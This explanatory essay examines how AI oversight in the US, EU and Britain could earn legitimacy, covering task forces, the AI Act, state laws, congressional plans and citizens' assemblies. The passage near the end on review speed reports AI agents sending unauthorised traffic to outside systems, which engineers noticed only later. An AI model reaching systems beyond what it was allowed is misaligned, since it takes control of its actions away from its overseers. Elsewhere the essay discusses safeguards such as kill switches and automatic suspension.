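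### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

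The Force first met in late October. One of its tasks is to consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. A vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud.

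Applying existing statutes helps legitimacy because legislatures passed them and courts can review how officials use them. But none of those statutes was written for a dangerous model, and the June order showed how far officials may stretch one. The consultation could add some input legitimacy if the report explained what each group asked for and why the government accepted or rejected it. Clayton's other job as an intelligence chief makes this harder, because intelligence chiefs are used to withholding reasons, and people who already doubt the government may not believe that he has shared all he can.

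### Binding rules in Europe and the states

The European Union has come closer to a reviewable power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers took effect in August 2026, a year after the developers' duties. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

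The Commission must state its grounds and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This law, which elected representatives passed, therefore contains most of the procedure for an urgent order, but it sets no fixed expiry date for the measure, and the Commission itself carries out the first review. The EU's courts are independent, but a full case usually takes more than a year, so a developer that needs a faster decision would have to ask for an interim ruling.

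American states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not let California stop a model. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that the laws of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will continue to set the standard companies must meet.

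Two Californian bills from 2025 proposed ways to oversee those who audit or certify AI. As introduced, SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, where people could report misconduct. The register is the more modest idea, but it fits Abiri's principles better. Under SB 813, private certifiers would have judged much of what counted as acceptable, and developers seeking legal protection would have had a reason to choose a lenient certifier.

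### What the new Congress plans

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and are preparing many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person.

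By early December there was still no consensus on which ideas would reach a final bill. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should override state ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws, and that her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes.

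Most of these plans concern what companies must do, not how officials may act against them. Some lawmakers want certain companies to keep a "kill switch" so that they can stop their own systems after a breach. That requirement would leave open who may order a shutdown, on what grounds, and how the order could be appealed. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and the limits on that authority would matter as much as Congress's decision to grant it.

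A binding law is unlikely while Trump is president. With 56 senators, the Democrats need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans if everyone voted. Congress doesn't need such large majorities to investigate. Senior House Democrats have asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, and from January they will be able to issue subpoenas. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI caucus, which plans to assess serious incidents quickly and inform Congress's response.

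### Asking the public

Legislators answer to voters, but the details of AI policy seldom decide elections. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, therefore proposes consulting the public directly. People would define the values and priorities, and experts would work out how to put them into practice. He suggests that consultation might later grow into a "People's Constitutional AI Council" with a role in oversight. Rose works for IBM and earlier helped Meta run public deliberations on AI, so he knows the method well and has a professional stake in it.

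The division of labour between experts and the public is not a clean one, because some questions involve both values and technical facts. For example, a model that blocks a few dangerous biology questions may also refuse some harmless ones. How many harmless refusals to accept is a question of values, but nobody can answer it sensibly without knowing how well the filter works. Experts and the public would have to deal with such questions together.

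Rose's main evidence that participation rebuilds trust comes from Taiwan. He cites Audrey Tang, its former digital minister, who found that new ways of involving citizens had helped to raise trust from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020. These figures are consistent with Rose's claim but do little to prove it, because much else changed in those years. Voters replaced an unpopular government in 2016, and in 2020 Taiwan contained COVID-19 unusually well, at a time when trust rose in many countries.

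A citizens' assembly usually recruits people by lottery, adjusts the group to resemble the population, and gives it time to question experts before it makes recommendations. Rose points to the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and Utah's Common Ground Panels on AI as recent American efforts. Belgium held a national assembly in early 2024, in which 60 people chosen largely at random discussed AI in Europe over three weekends. They had time to learn, but they could not influence the most important law, the AI Act, because EU negotiators had settled its main terms the previous December.

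In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, gave the public a more direct influence on a model. About 1,000 Americans went online to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, without the long discussion of an assembly. Roughly half of what they favoured overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on its own. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's version showed less social bias. So public rules can shape a model without making it less capable. But Anthropic chose the question, edited the results and decided what to do with the model, which falls short of the public authorship that Abiri has in mind.

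### Embryos and crops

Two British cases suggest that timing matters, and that mass participation may matter less than its advocates think. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. Four years later the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the new techniques. Its 16 members included doctors, social workers, a lawyer and a theologian. In 1984 they recommended allowing research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence from a new statutory authority.

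Three members opposed embryo research altogether. In 1985, the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill to ban it, but the bill failed because it ran out of time. Medical bodies meanwhile set up a voluntary licensing authority, which followed Warnock's limit until Parliament acted. In 1990, the Commons backed research by 364 to 193, and the statutory regulator opened the next year. By law, a majority of its members had to come from outside medicine and embryo research.

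Britain kept the 14-day limit for decades. The limit was simple enough for anyone to understand, and researchers who broke it risked prison. The voluntary authority probably helped too, because it gave legislators a working example. The White House accord could in principle give Congress one as well. But the British scheme was always meant to lead to a statute, which a government inquiry had already recommended, while Trump presents self-policing as the alternative to legislation.

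The government's debate on genetically modified crops, "GM Nation?", involved far more people and settled much less. It ran for six weeks in the summer of 2003, with hundreds of local meetings and about 37,000 completed questionnaires. More than half of the respondents did not want GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. But participants had chosen to take part, and a separate survey by university researchers that year found a more divided public, with 36 per cent opposed to GM food, 13 per cent in favour and many undecided.

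By then supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own products, and campaigners had spent years pulling up trial crops. The results of the government's main farm trials came out only after the debate had ended. In March 2004 ministers approved one variety of GM maize with conditions, and its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks. Many participants in the debate had suspected that the government had already made up its mind.

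The cases differ in more than timing, so they don't establish that early inquiries work and late debates fail. In vitro fertilisation gave people children they badly wanted, while GM crops offered shoppers very little. The Warnock Committee also consisted of appointees, and most of the public took no part. Unlike the GM debate, it produced a proposal that Parliament could turn into law.

AI in late 2026 resembles both cases. Opinion on data centres has hardened, much as it had on GM food. But Americans' answers about who should control frontier models still change a great deal with the wording of the question, which suggests that many have not made up their minds. An inquiry could still influence them if it reported before they decided.

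### Theatre, experts, speed and conflicting wishes

The best-supported objection is that procedures can be merely for show. Abiri shares this concern and cites the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that organisations can win deference by displaying policies and review boards that change little in practice. Participation can also backfire. In an experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) found that, compared with when politicians decided without a citizens' panel, political support was higher when a government adopted a panel's recommendations and lower when it rejected them.

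In 2019 French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter". His government then weakened or dropped many of them, and in 2021 the members gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. A government would do better not to consult citizens about AI if it does not intend to change anything. If it is open to change, it could promise in advance to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date and to explain every refusal.

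A second complaint is that independent experts, whom Americans prefer to any other kind of AI regulator, are unelected. Judges are unelected too, and a legislature can authorise experts, limit their powers and remove them. The British embryo regulator reduced the problem further by giving people from outside the field a majority. There is better evidence for the worry that experts depend on the industry. Nguyen describes evaluators who take the companies' money and later go to work for them, which is already happening.

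Review might also be too slow for a fast threat. But it doesn't delay the first response if officials can act before it, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that most of the time is lost before officials act. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. For threats that leave no time for a human decision, they point to stock exchanges, which halt trading automatically when prices move beyond a preset limit. Developers could similarly be required to suspend their agents as soon as one reaches an outside system without permission. The objection is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, because even an immediate order cannot recall the copies.

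Finally, the public may want things that conflict. In polls, Americans lean towards restricting AI but also want to develop it faster than China. No procedure can satisfy both wishes when they conflict. An assembly can make its 60 members face the trade-off, but they cannot settle it for everyone else. That decision belongs to a legislature, which would have to say openly which wish it was putting second and defend the choice at the next election.
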